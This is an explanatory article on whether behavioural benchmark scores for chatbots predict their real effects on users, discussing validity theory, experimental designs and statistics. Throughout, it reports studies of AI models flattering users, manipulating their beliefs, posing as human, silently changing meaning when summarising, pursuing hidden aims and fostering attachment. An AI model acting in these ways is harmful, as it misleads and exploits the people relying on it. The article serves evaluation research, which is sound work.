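# Do behavioural benchmark scores predict how AI systems affect their users?

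## From model behaviour to effects on people

A behavioural benchmark uses a fixed set of prompts or simulated conversations and a scoring rule to measure how an AI model tends to behave. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Depending on the benchmark, the score reflects how often a model flatters its users, manipulates them, presents itself as human, sounds more confident than it should or gives sound advice. The scoring rule always applies to text, but buyers, regulators and journalists often take the score as evidence of whether the person who reads that text ends up misinformed, dependent, lonelier or better at a task. Researchers can test that inference only by measuring people.

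*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a typical case. It uses 660 prompts meant to draw out "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that steer users against their own intentions. The prompts cover six patterns: favouring the developer's own products, feigning friendship to keep the user talking, sycophancy (agreeing with, flattering or affirming users beyond what the facts or good advice warrant), posing as a person, producing harmful content, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rewording it. The team gave each prompt once to 14 models, then used three language models to check every reply for the pattern. Average rates ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, all of which newer models have since replaced.

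Suppose a bank wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about savings. It picks the model with the lowest rate of manipulative replies, inferring that this model will not mislead customers. The paper encourages this inference by calling the Claude 3 models "the safest model family for users to interact with" in a caption, although no users took part in the study.

### The chain from prompt to outcome

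The buyer's conclusion depends on a chain of inferences from test prompts to the model's replies, a judge's labels on those replies, an aggregate score, real conversations, the user's response, and a lasting outcome. Any one of these inferences can be wrong even if the others are right.

Kran and colleagues wrote adversarial prompts to provoke the behaviour they were testing for, and had language models write more in the same style. Sneaking appeared in 79% of the relevant tests, but that is the rate under provocation, and customers asking about interest rates are not trying to provoke it. ImpactBench is a larger benchmark that covers ten models and more than 800 behaviours. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* states that the benchmark's scores do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

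The replies that customers read may also differ from those scored in the benchmark. A bank's chatbot, for example, runs on standing instructions from the bank (a "system prompt") and often has a memory and a search tool. Kran and colleagues could not test commercial products with their private system prompts, and they acknowledge that added tools might change the rates they measured.

Another problem with labels is that people disagree about what they are labelling. *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026) studied dark patterns in creative work with AI. Its three authors independently marked the same 24 outputs for five patterns and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.630 for "tone policing" and 0.111 for sycophancy. The raters often noticed flattery but could not agree on how much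 was excessive. The sample is too small for the exact figure to mean much, but more texts would not remove the disagreement, because it comes from the concept itself. An AI judge (a language model that labels or scores another model's responses) can apply one reading of "excessive" very consistently, but the buyer will not know whose reading it is. AI judges can also favour models from their own family. In DarkBench, the Gemini judge rated Gemini models' replies as less biased towards Google's products than the GPT and Claude judges did.

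Averaging across behaviours hides what the buyer most needs to know, which is how often a model shows the behaviours that matter for their use. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro both averaged 48% on DarkBench, but GPT-4 Turbo produced harmful content in 69% of the tests for it and Gemini in 37%. In the tests for sneaking, where a model changes the meaning of the user's text, the rates were 69% and 94%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the best average, did this in 84% of the sneaking tests. A bank whose chatbot summarises contract terms should care much more about sneaking than about whether the model will write a fake news story.

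How often a model's failures reach users depends partly on how often users make the relevant requests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes multiplying a model's failure rate by the share of real queries that raise the matter. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those for hateful or toxic content. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, these kinds of requests made up about 0.05% and 0.14% of queries. That gives roughly 1 and 7 failures per 100,000 queries, a proportionally much wider gap than the refusal rates suggest. Real conversations also continue past the first reply, so a test of single replies can miss what a model does later. In one ImpactBench simulation, a model offered a balanced way to think about a job offer, then told the simulated user to turn the job down when pressed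 for an answer.

The effect of a model's output also depends on the person reading it. Readers may ignore a manipulative sentence, see through it or already believe what it promotes, and a bland sentence may sway them. Yu and colleagues give the example of a toxicity score that falls from 0.48 to 0.23. This does not necessarily halve the harm to users, because nobody has established how much harm a unit of the score represents. Even a measured change in a person may not last. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) recorded people's beliefs just before and just after a conversation with a chatbot, and note that they cannot tell whether the shifts lasted for hours, days or weeks. People may also not act on a changed belief. For example, a customer might leave the chat convinced that risky investments pay off but never buy one.

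If the bank's customers are misled, their complaints won't show which step went wrong. Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) pointed out in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that when a prediction from a test score fails, the fault may lie in the test, in the theory that connects it to the outcome, or in the experiment.

### Reliability and the kinds of validity

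The vocabulary for these failures comes from psychological and educational testing, and AI researchers have lately taken it over.

A benchmark is reliable if the same model gets the same result when tested again in the same way. The ImpactBench team had its AI judge mark the same conversations three times, and all three verdicts agreed in 82.5% of cases. A reliable benchmark can still measure the wrong thing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that a benchmark can return the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is supposed to cover.

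Content validity is how fully a test's items cover the concept it is meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of a mathematics benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American school competition that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is a poor guide to how it handles awkward ones. A manipulation benchmark of single prompts has a similar gap, because it doesn't test slow persuasion over ten turns.

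Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure, such as mathematical reasoning or manipulativeness, which cannot be observed directly. One way to check it is to see which scores correlate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that scores on two mathematics benchmarks should agree with each other more closely than either agrees with a test of history trivia. If they don't, both may be measuring a general ability to do well on benchmarks. Behavioural scores can also reflect something other than what they are meant to measure. Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model, favoured its maker's products in only 8% of the DarkBench tests for that pattern, although its overall rate across the benchmark was high. Kran and colleagues suspect that the low figure reflects limited capability, in which case a buyer would be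 wrong to interpret it as restraint.

Criterion validity is the degree to which a score agrees with an outside outcome that matters, which measurement specialists call the criterion. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate it with an employer who has no interest in whether a worker can manipulate blocks, except that the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. They divide it by timing:

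- Concurrent validity concerns a criterion measured at essentially the same time as the score. Shen and colleagues ran several existing manipulation detectors over 1,035 conversations and compared the results with how far each person's belief had moved in that same conversation. Eight of the nine measures showed no significant relation.
- Predictive validity concerns a criterion measured later. A researcher could score a dozen companion chatbots in January and measure the loneliness of their users in June. For AI systems, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) equates this with predicting performance in real-world deployment.

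External validity is the degree to which a finding holds for other people, settings and systems. The participants in Shen and colleagues' study lived in the United States and Britain, had a mean age of 42 and talked to one model, GPT-4o, about everyday decisions. The results therefore cannot show whether a lonely fifteen-year-old would respond in the same way to a companion app.

Cronbach and Meehl treat validity as a property of the inferences drawn from a test, not of the test itself: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same benchmark score can therefore support one conclusion well and another badly. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick restated his 1989 definition: validity is a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations people draw from scores and the actions they take on them. He added that whether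 an interpretation carries over to other groups and settings is always an empirical question, so validation is never quite finished.

Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) turned the idea into a procedure. Anyone who proposes to use a score should write out the inferences that lead from the test responses to the conclusion, and the assumptions behind each, and then ask how plausible they are. More ambitious claims need more support, and support for an interpretation does not automatically extend to a use based on it. For the bank, DarkBench could measure very well how models answer 660 provocative prompts and still be a bad basis for choosing a chatbot. If the bank did find the score useless for its purpose, that would not prove that Kran and colleagues measured the behaviour badly.

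### Measuring what happens to people

A criterion for effects on users has to come from users. Researchers draw on a small stock of measures.

| Outcome | What the participant does | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Rates agreement with a statement on a slider, before and after the conversation | Self-report |
| Trust | Answers a questionnaire on how dependable or honest the system seems | Self-report |
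| Wellbeing | Fills in a scale for loneliness, mood or life satisfaction, often repeatedly over weeks | Self-report |
| Reliance | Makes a decision after seeing the system's advice, and follows it or not | Behaviour |
| Money | Donates, bets or pays a real sum | Behaviour |
| Task accuracy | Answers questions or solves problems with the system's help | Behaviour |

Shen and colleagues used a slider to measure how much a chatbot shifted participants' beliefs. Participants chose a question they might ask in real life, such as whether to start investing. They then rated a related statement from 0 to 100, such as "investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high". After five to ten exchanges with the chatbot, they rated the statement again, and the difference between the two ratings is the belief shift. The researchers preferred a continuous slider to a scale with a few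 fixed steps because it registers small changes and leaves more room for ratings to move near the ends.

How they analyse the change in ratings matters as much as the slider used to collect them. Shifts in their data averaged about 16 points in size, but the median shift was near zero because people moved in both directions. Measuring how much people changed can therefore lead to a different conclusion than measuring whether they changed in the direction the chatbot was pushing, even with the same conversations.

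Self-reports are easy to collect, and they are necessary for some outcomes, such as loneliness, that only the person affected can judge. They are also easy to distort. Participants may guess what the researcher hopes to find, or change their rating simply because they were asked the same question twice. Shen and colleagues added distractor questions to reduce these effects, and they suggest that later studies also measure what people are willing to pay. Behaviour is harder to fake when it costs participants money. PersuasionForGood, an older dataset in their survey of the field, records whether persuasion led to real donations.

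Users' behaviour also needs interpreting. In a common measure of reliance, people make an estimate, see the system's advice, and then make a final estimate. The weight they give the advice is the change in their estimate divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who starts at 40, sees advice of 60 and ends at 50 has given it a weight of one half. Whether that weight is good or bad depends on whether the advice was right. Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and not following it when it is wrong, so a study of it must include some wrong advice. Trust and reliance also need separate measures, because a person can report deep trust in a chatbot and still disregard what it recommends.

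Researchers mostly use two tools to connect a score with any of these outcomes. The first is the correlation coefficient, *r*, which measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, from −1 (one falls steadily as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variation. A correlation does not show what causes it. For example, lonely people may seek out affectionate chatbots, in which case affection and loneliness would be correlated even if the chatbots had no effect on anyone.

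A randomised experiment assigns participants to versions of a system by chance, so the groups differ on average only in which version they received. If their outcomes then differ by more than chance would explain, the version caused the difference. Shen and colleagues randomly assigned people to six versions of one chatbot, which differed in whether the chatbot had a hidden aim, whether that aim was harmful or benign, and whether it used the person's profile.

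The result of such a comparison is usually a difference between averages. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a control group moved an average of 15.3 points on a 0–100 scale towards the belief a manipulative chatbot was promoting. A second group, whose screens flagged the manipulation as it happened, moved an average of 3.3 points. The standard deviations, which measure the spread among individuals, were 25 and 23 points, so the spread within each group was much larger than the difference between the averages.

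Most studies apply these two tools within a single model, which does not settle the bank's question. Researchers can show that a behaviour affects people by changing one chatbot's instructions, or that more manipulative conversations had larger effects by correlating labels with outcomes. But the bank is choosing between models, which also differ in fluency, accuracy, tone and many other ways. To learn whether the model with a rate of 30% misleads fewer people than the one with 60%, researchers have to measure the effects on users of many models.

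### Two claims a benchmark may make

A benchmark can support a claim about how a model behaves or about how much that behaviour affects users. Manipulation researchers distinguish propensity, which is how often a model shows a behaviour, from efficacy, which is how far an interaction with the model changes a person's beliefs or actions.

Knowing how a model behaves is useful in its own right. Cronbach and Meehl observe that when a test is a sample of the work, the behaviour in it may be an end in itself. For example, a bank that forbids its chatbot to pose as a human, as a matter of principle, can test whether the chatbot complies without knowing how posing as a human affects customers. The test needs realistic prompts, trustworthy labels and the version of the chatbot that the bank will run. If the bank wants to know whether customers will make worse decisions, it can only find out from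 measurements of people.

Published benchmarks tend to blur the difference between how a model behaves and how it affects people. On its page explaining how to read ImpactBench, MIT Media Lab says that the scores are "not direct measures of downstream effects on users" and that passing a test for supporting users' agency does not show that anyone became more autonomous. Yet the same page calls the platform a benchmark of "AI Impact on Humans" and offers a one-page "AI Nutrition Label" to help with a first choice between models, and MIT Media Lab's *Whether AI supports mental health or encourages harm?* invites the public to compare models on what matters to them or their family. The claims made for HumaneBench, which scored the replies of 15 models in 800 scenarios, go further. Its founder told Rumage (2025), in *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?*, that the benchmark addresses the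 failure to measure how AI systems affect human wellbeing, and the organisation plans a certificate that users could look for when choosing a model.

A nutrition label lists what is in the packet. Its sugar figure is useful for judging health effects because other researchers spent decades measuring what sugar does to people who eat it. MIT Media Lab acknowledges that its own label still needs this kind of research, calling the linking of scores to real outcomes "an essential next step". Cronbach and Meehl held that the user of a test at that stage has no justification for basing a final decision on it, and can treat its results at most as suggestions that other evidence must confirm. By that rule, the bank may use the score to draw up a shortlist, and should then find out what happens to a few hundred customers who try the shortlisted models.

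## How to test whether a score predicts an outcome

The bank could find out which model to buy by trying its shortlisted models on a few hundred customers, but this would not show whether the benchmark had helped it choose a good shortlist. Known-groups tests, dose-response experiments and conversation-level correlations give some evidence on that from a single model. Only a cross-model study, in which researchers score many models and randomly assign people to them, directly tests whether a leaderboard ranks models by their effect on people.

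### Known-groups tests

A known-groups test checks whether people exposed to a high-scoring version of a system differ as expected from people exposed to a low-scoring one. Researchers usually take one model and write two sets of instructions, one to bring out the behaviour and one to suppress it. They run the benchmark on both versions to confirm that the scores differ, randomly assign each participant to one version, and compare the outcomes. AnthroBench, a benchmark of human-like behaviour, was tested by its developers in roughly this way.

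If the outcomes differ, the change of instructions caused the difference, but not necessarily by changing the scored behaviour. Telling a model to be warmer might also make its replies longer or less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how far 19 models could shift the political opinions of British adults. The results include two releases of GPT-4o, probably of the same size. Compared with a control group, the March 2025 release moved opinions by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale and the August 2024 release by 8.6. The newer release also made fewer accurate claims, so a researcher who had scored only accuracy might have concluded that falsehoods persuade people. Yet a different model, Llama 3.1 405B, did not become significantly more persuasive when told to use made-up information.

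Even that result is weak evidence. The instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the two groups of participants read much the same thing. A known-groups test that finds no difference counts against the benchmark only if the two versions behaved very differently.

The opposite problem is that a benchmark can pass too easily. Researchers tend to build versions of a model that are more extreme than anything on the market, and a benchmark that distinguishes these may still fail to distinguish commercial models. *The reliability paradox* describes a related problem in psychology, where a laboratory task can produce the same effect in group after group and still rank individuals poorly. If an effect is nearly the same for everyone, it is easy to detect on average, but people differ too little to be ranked reliably. Similarly, flattery might affect everyone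 who encounters it, but the leading chatbots might all flatter about equally, which would leave little difference to rank them by.

### Dose-response experiments

A dose-response experiment tests several levels of the behaviour to show how its effect changes from one level to the next. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tries to build a relationship with its user. They used a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activations to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. They applied different multiples of the vector to Llama 3.1 70B to make five versions, from cold and formal (−1) to warm and eager to befriend (+1). In a check with 297 people, relationship-seeking rose linearly with the multiplier, and the replies stayed coherent.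 The researchers then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to the versions for short conversations every weekday for four weeks.

Attachment peaked with the moderately relationship-seeking versions and was lower with the most intense one. Correlation can miss this kind of pattern. Suppose, for simplicity, that five evenly spaced levels of a behaviour produce average attachment scores of 40, 50, 54, 50 and 40. The correlation between level and attachment is exactly zero, although the level completely determines the outcome. A known-groups test that compared only the two extremes would find no difference either. A leaderboard that always ranks less of the behaviour as better would also mislead, because toning down a very effusive chatbot might make its users more attached to it.

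Steering has an advantage over written instructions because participants cannot easily undo it through conversation. But it changes only one model, and applying the results to a leaderboard requires an extra assumption. Kirk and colleagues also had an AI judge score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, and placed the median 2025 model at a multiplier of 0.28. The attachment curve at 0.28 predicts how attached that model's users will become only if two models with the same score have the same effect, even when one is funnier or remembers more. The experiment cannot show whether this is true, because participants did not talk to the other 99 or so models.

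### Conversation-level correlations

To calculate a conversation-level correlation, researchers measure each participant before and after a chat, score the transcript, and correlate the score with that person's change. Shen and colleagues did this when they compared manipulation detectors with belief shifts. These studies can use ordinary conversations, and each conversation yields one data point, so a sample of a thousand or more is feasible.

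Comparing high-pressure and low-pressure conversations can mislead because researchers don't control how much pressure the chatbot applies. A chatbot responds to the person it is talking to, and a stubborn user may provoke more pressure than one who agrees straight away. If stubborn users also change their minds less, high-pressure conversations can show small belief shifts even when pressure works. The topic can distort the result in a similar way, because people hold some beliefs more firmly than others.

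Researchers can avoid this problem by using the score to choose what the model does, and then running an experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would shift the user's opinion. In new conversations, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The researchers randomly assigned conversations to use this selection or not. Selection made two open-source Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive, but commercial models only 0.6 points more persuasive on average. This is much stronger evidence for a transcript score than a correlation, because the researchers controlled which replies people saw. However, the experiment only compares replies from the same model. A score that picks the more persuasive of two Llama replies may not correctly rank Llama against GPT-4o.

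One of the two relations can be positive while the other is negative. The figures in this table are invented. Each cell gives a conversation's manipulation score and how many points the user's belief moved towards what the chatbot was promoting.

| Model | First conversation | Second conversation | Third conversation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | score 1, shift 10 | score 2, shift 12 | score 3, shift 14 | score 2, shift 12 |
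| B | score 4, shift 6 | score 5, shift 8 | score 6, shift 10 | score 5, shift 8 |
| C | score 7, shift 2 | score 8, shift 4 | score 9, shift 6 | score 8, shift 4 |

Within each model, conversations with higher manipulation scores shift users' beliefs more, with a correlation of +1. Across models, the correlation between average score and average belief shift is −1. Pooling all nine conversations, regardless of model, gives a correlation of −0.71. A bank that chose Model A for its low manipulation score would get the chatbot that shifts its customers' beliefs the most.

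This could easily happen with real models. Model A might know a lot and persuade people with facts, while Model C argues badly and falls back on pressure. Pressure might make each model slightly more persuasive, but knowledge would matter more. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all their experimental conditions, and a manipulation score would not normally count those claims. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) argue in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* that it is most common when people draw conclusions about one level, such as individuals, from data about another, such as populations. Applying conversation-level results to a leaderboard is an inference of this kind.

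### Cross-model studies

In a cross-model study, researchers run the benchmark on every model, randomly assign people to the models, average the outcomes of each model's users, and correlate these averages with the scores. Each model contributes one data point, no matter how many people use it. Without random assignment, differences between the people who choose each model could be mistaken for effects of the models.

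Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, came close to this design. They had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American political issues, and randomly assigned 25,982 people to read a message by a model, a message by a human, or no message. They also scored the messages for features such as length, readability, moral language and emotional language, and for "task completion", meaning whether the text was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Only task completion reliably predicted how persuasive the models were. A leaderboard that used emotional language as a proxy for manipulation would have been a poor guide to which models changed minds. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and people read single messages without being able to reply, so the finding needs further testing.

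Two experiments on professional work, both titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, used the same design with a different kind of score. In the later one (Merali, 2025), over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers worked with one of 13 models or with none. Experts also graded what the models produced alone on the analytical tasks. Those grades rose by about half a point out of seven for every tenfold increase in the computation used to train the model. People working with the models got grades of around 4.3, whichever model they had. Choosing a model by its solo grade would therefore not have improved the quality of people's work, although newer models did save them time. Each of the 14 groups had only about 36 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest trend. The earlier experiment (Merali, 2024) also used 13 models and found that the grades of 300 professional translators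 did rise with training computation. A score may therefore predict the outcome for one kind of work and not for another.

A cross-model study does not show why a score predicts an outcome. A flattery score, for example, might predict bad decisions only because models that flatter a lot also make more mistakes. A buyer may not care why, as long as the association also holds for the next generation of models. But the reason matters a great deal to a developer who trains a model to flatter less, because the training could lower the score without improving users' decisions. The developer also needs a known-groups test or a dose-response experiment.

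### Noisy measures

Measurement error makes correlations look weaker than they are. A measure's reliability, in the statistical sense, is the share of its variation that reflects real differences and not noise, from 0 to 1. *Reliability and statistical power* gives the standard formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of score × reliability of outcome)

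Suppose the true correlation between a benchmark score and users' belief shifts is 0.50, and the score has a reliability of 0.8 and the outcome one of 0.5. The observed correlation would then be 0.50 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.32. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation explained, so the score would appear to explain about 10% of the variation in belief shifts instead of 25%.

Unreliable measurement weakens a comparison of two groups less, because the researchers know which version each person used. *A standard for test reliability in group research* shows that only the reliability of the outcome measure affects such a comparison. If that reliability is 0.5, a true difference of 0.50 standard deviations appears as about 0.35 (0.50 × √0.5).

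In a cross-model study, the outcome is each model's average over its users, and researchers can make it more reliable by recruiting more users per model. The sampling variance of each average is the variance between individuals divided by the number of people per model. Reliability is the variance between models' true averages divided by the sum of that variance and the sampling variance. Individual belief shifts in Shen and colleagues' data had a standard deviation of about 22 points. If the models' true averages had a standard deviation of 3 points, 50 people per model would give a reliability of 9 ÷ (9 + 484/50), or about 0.48. With 500 people per model, it would be 0.90. If the standard deviation between models were half as large, the study would need four times as many people to reach the same reliability.

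Researchers can also use the formula in reverse, dividing the observed correlation by the square root to estimate the correlation between perfectly reliable measures. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) did this for nine automated tests of persuasiveness, all run on the same 15 models. The tests used AI judges, simulated users (language models playing the people to be persuaded) or other automatic scoring, with no human participants. Eight of the nine were reliable, yet their rankings of the models agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.25. Correcting for unreliability raised this only to 0.29, so noise was not the main reason for the disagreement.

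*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared how often models answered exam questions correctly on their own with how often people did so using the same models. Across questions, the correlation was about 0.45. If the two accuracies had really been the same, random error would only have lowered the correlation to between 0.88 and 0.94, so noise does not explain the result.

Correcting for unreliability can overstate how useful a benchmark is if it removes error that still affects the people using the score. It is fair to correct for unreliability in the outcome, because the bank cares about what really happens to customers. It is not fair to correct for unreliability in the score, because the bank has to choose by the published score, which includes that noise. In the worked example, correcting for the outcome alone gives 0.32 ÷ √0.5, or about 0.45, rather than the 0.50 from correcting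 for both.

### Too few models

Suppose a cross-model study of ten models finds a correlation of 0.60 between score and outcome. That sounds strong, but ten data points leave a great deal of room for chance. The usual way to calculate the uncertainty is the Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale of correlations so that the error is roughly symmetrical:

1. Transform the correlation: z = ½ × ln((1 + 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60)) = ½ × ln 4 = 0.693.
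2. Find the standard error, which depends only on the number of models: 1 ÷ √(10 − 3) = 0.378.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors either way: 0.693 ± 0.741, or −0.048 to 1.434.
4. Transform both ends back with r = (e²ᶻ − 1) ÷ (e²ᶻ + 1), which gives −0.05 to 0.89.

The 95% interval therefore runs from no relation to a very strong one. With 30 models and the same observed correlation, it would run from 0.31 to 0.79. Recruiting more people for the same ten models would make each model's average more accurate, but ten would still be a small sample of the models the benchmark is supposed to rank.

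A study with many participants can still give an imprecise estimate of the correlation between a score and an outcome. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight prompting strategies, such as telling stories or giving facts, in experiments with almost 77,000 people. The strategies that produced more checkable claims also persuaded people more. The average correlation was 0.76, but its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

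The calculation also assumes that the models are independent, which is rarely true. Three sizes of Llama share much of their training data and methods, and may behave more like one model than three. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models from 31 families. To calculate their intervals, they repeatedly drew random samples of whole families rather than individual models, so that they would not count closely related models as independent evidence. If the ten models in the example came from five developers, an interval that accounted for this could be even wider than −0.05 to 0.89.

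### Models that score alike

A correlation also depends on how much the models differ. If every model on a leaderboard scores between 90 and 92, the score is very unlikely to predict differences in outcomes among them, even if it could easily distinguish a model at 90 from one at 40. Statisticians call this range restriction.

Comparing only models with similar scores lowers the correlation. For example, if the correlation is 0.60 across a wide range of models and the total variance of the outcome is set at 1, the score accounts for 0.36 of that variance (0.60 squared) and everything else for 0.64. If the leading models' scores have half the standard deviation, they have a quarter of the variance. Among those models, the score therefore accounts for only 0.09, while the other 0.64 stays the same. The score's share is then 0.09 ÷ 0.73, or about 12%, and the correlation falls to 0.35, even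 though the behaviour affects people as much as before.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2024 experiment, task completion predicted persuasiveness across models of all sizes, but the two most advanced models both had perfect task completion scores, so the measure could not help anyone choose between them. Dementaviciute and colleagues found a similar pattern, with agreement between their reliable tests averaging 0.35 among ten smaller models and 0.00 among the five most advanced. Range restriction may not be the whole explanation, since the advanced models also refused some tasks but not others, and five models is a very small sample.

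Researchers can widen the range of scores by adding old and weak models, but the resulting correlation may overstate how useful the score is to buyers. The bank will never consider a three-billion-parameter model from 2024, so it needs to know the correlation among the models it might buy. Desai and colleagues instead dealt with narrow ranges by dropping four benchmarks on which the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the scale.

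### Beyond general capability

A score that correlates strongly with an outcome may still add nothing to what buyers already know. More capable models tend to do better on many tests, and their users may also make better decisions. A behavioural score could then predict those decisions only because it tracks capability, and the bank could use a general leaderboard instead. A score has incremental validity if adding it improves predictions based on other available information.

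Desai and colleagues found that BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, may largely measure reasoning ability. In one question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym and asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Across models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other tests of bias.

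The simplest check is a partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities agree once researchers have removed what a third, here general capability, predicts. If the two quantities correlate with capability at a and b, the partial correlation is the correlation between them minus ab, divided by √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). In Dementaviciute and colleagues' comparison, one test asked models to win over a simulated user on matters of opinion, and another asked them to persuade one to eat less meat. The two rankings correlated at 0.56 with each other, and at 0.90 and 0.63 with general capability. Since 0.90 × 0.63 is 0.57, the partial correlation is about zero, so the 0.56 correlation alone doesn't show that both tests measured persuasiveness. The same calculation would apply if one of the two rankings were a human outcome.

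Another approach is to test whether the score improves predictions for held-out cases. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, adapted this idea to benchmarks of paid professional work, using 96 model configurations. Three factors drawn from the other benchmarks predicted the held-out scores slightly better than a single general factor, although the advantage disappeared with some statistical methods. Release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor, so a validation study should also control for it. Zhu had no data on human outcomes and could only predict benchmark scores from other benchmark scores. To test a behavioural score, researchers would first predict each model's effect on people from its capability and release date, then add the score and see whether predictions for new models improve.

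### What to settle in advance

All these calculations involve many choices, and researchers who make those choices after seeing the data can often find a version that favours the benchmark. Preregistration prevents this by recording the plan before the study begins.

The plan should specify one main outcome and how the researchers will measure it. For the bank, that could be the share of customers who choose the worse of two savings accounts after talking to the chatbot. If the outcome is a belief, the plan also has to define what counts as a change. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separates people who initially oppose what the model promotes from those who are neutral or already agree. The researchers record whether the opponents switch sides and whether the others move further towards the model's position.

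They report both results relative to people who read flip cards without using any AI. A comparison group like this shows whether the differences between models matter. For example, the worst chatbot might still mislead fewer customers than the bank's printed leaflet. The comparison group does not affect the correlation between scores and outcomes, because subtracting the same baseline from every model's outcome leaves their order and spacing unchanged.

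The follow-up should be long enough to measure the harm in question. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on their opinions remained. Effects can also change with repeated use. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants at first found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points. A benchmark that predicts first impressions may therefore not predict effects a month later. The plan should also state how the analysis will treat participants who drop out.

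The population should match the people the buyer has in mind, and the models should match those on offer. The plan also needs a rule for refusals. Some of the models that Dementaviciute and colleagues tested declined to argue for false claims. When they counted only the paragraphs that supported the claim, the average correlation between that test and the others rose from −0.26 to 0.38. The rule can count refusals as failures, to measure how the model will perform for customers, or exclude them, to measure what it could do if it complied.

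Finally, the researchers should decide how strong an association must be to be useful, which depends on how much the models differ in their effects. Suppose the share of customers who choose the worse account has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across models. If the correlation is 0.50, one fewer customer in every hundred would be expected to choose the worse account with a model that scores one standard deviation better. The bank can weigh that difference against the price of the model and the risk of rejecting a better model because of its score.

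A plan might require the whole 95% interval for the correlation to lie above 0.30. If the observed correlation were 0.60, meeting this requirement would take about 30 independent models. At 500 people per model, the study would need 15,000 participants, about a fifth of the number that Hackenburg and colleagues recruited.

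## How often benchmarks have been checked against outside evidence

Few published benchmarks come with any comparison to outside evidence. Bean and colleagues made the broadest count, starting with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search and an automated screen reduced these to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed list of questions about each. Two reviewers independently read a random 46 of the papers. Their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52, so the review's percentages are approximate.

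Only 16% of the papers used a statistical test or reported any uncertainty when comparing models. In the rest, a reader cannot tell whether a two-point lead is more than noise. About 53% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, but the reviewers counted even an argument that the design came closer to what users want.

One of the questions, which comes close to criterion validity, is whether the authors compared their results with results from a more realistic setting. The example given is comparing scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with how well a model supports doctors in practice. The reviewers answered yes for 23 papers and no for 308, and classed another 119 benchmarks as realistic in themselves. The paper's main text puts comparisons with a realistic setting at 31.2%, which seems to combine the 23 with the 119. The 23 alone make up about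 5%, and they did not necessarily measure people, since a more realistic setting can be another automated test. Some of the same Oxford researchers have run a medical trial that did measure people.

About a third of the papers reported a human baseline, which measures how well people do on the test themselves. The baseline can show whether a model outperforms people, but not how people fare when they use the model.

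Most of these benchmarks test abilities such as reasoning or coding, and only 8% concern alignment, the category that includes harmlessness. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are closer to behavioural benchmarks and cover bias, toxicity, privacy, resistance to misuse and similar concerns. They assigned each benchmark to one team member, had another check the result, and describe their counts as indicative.

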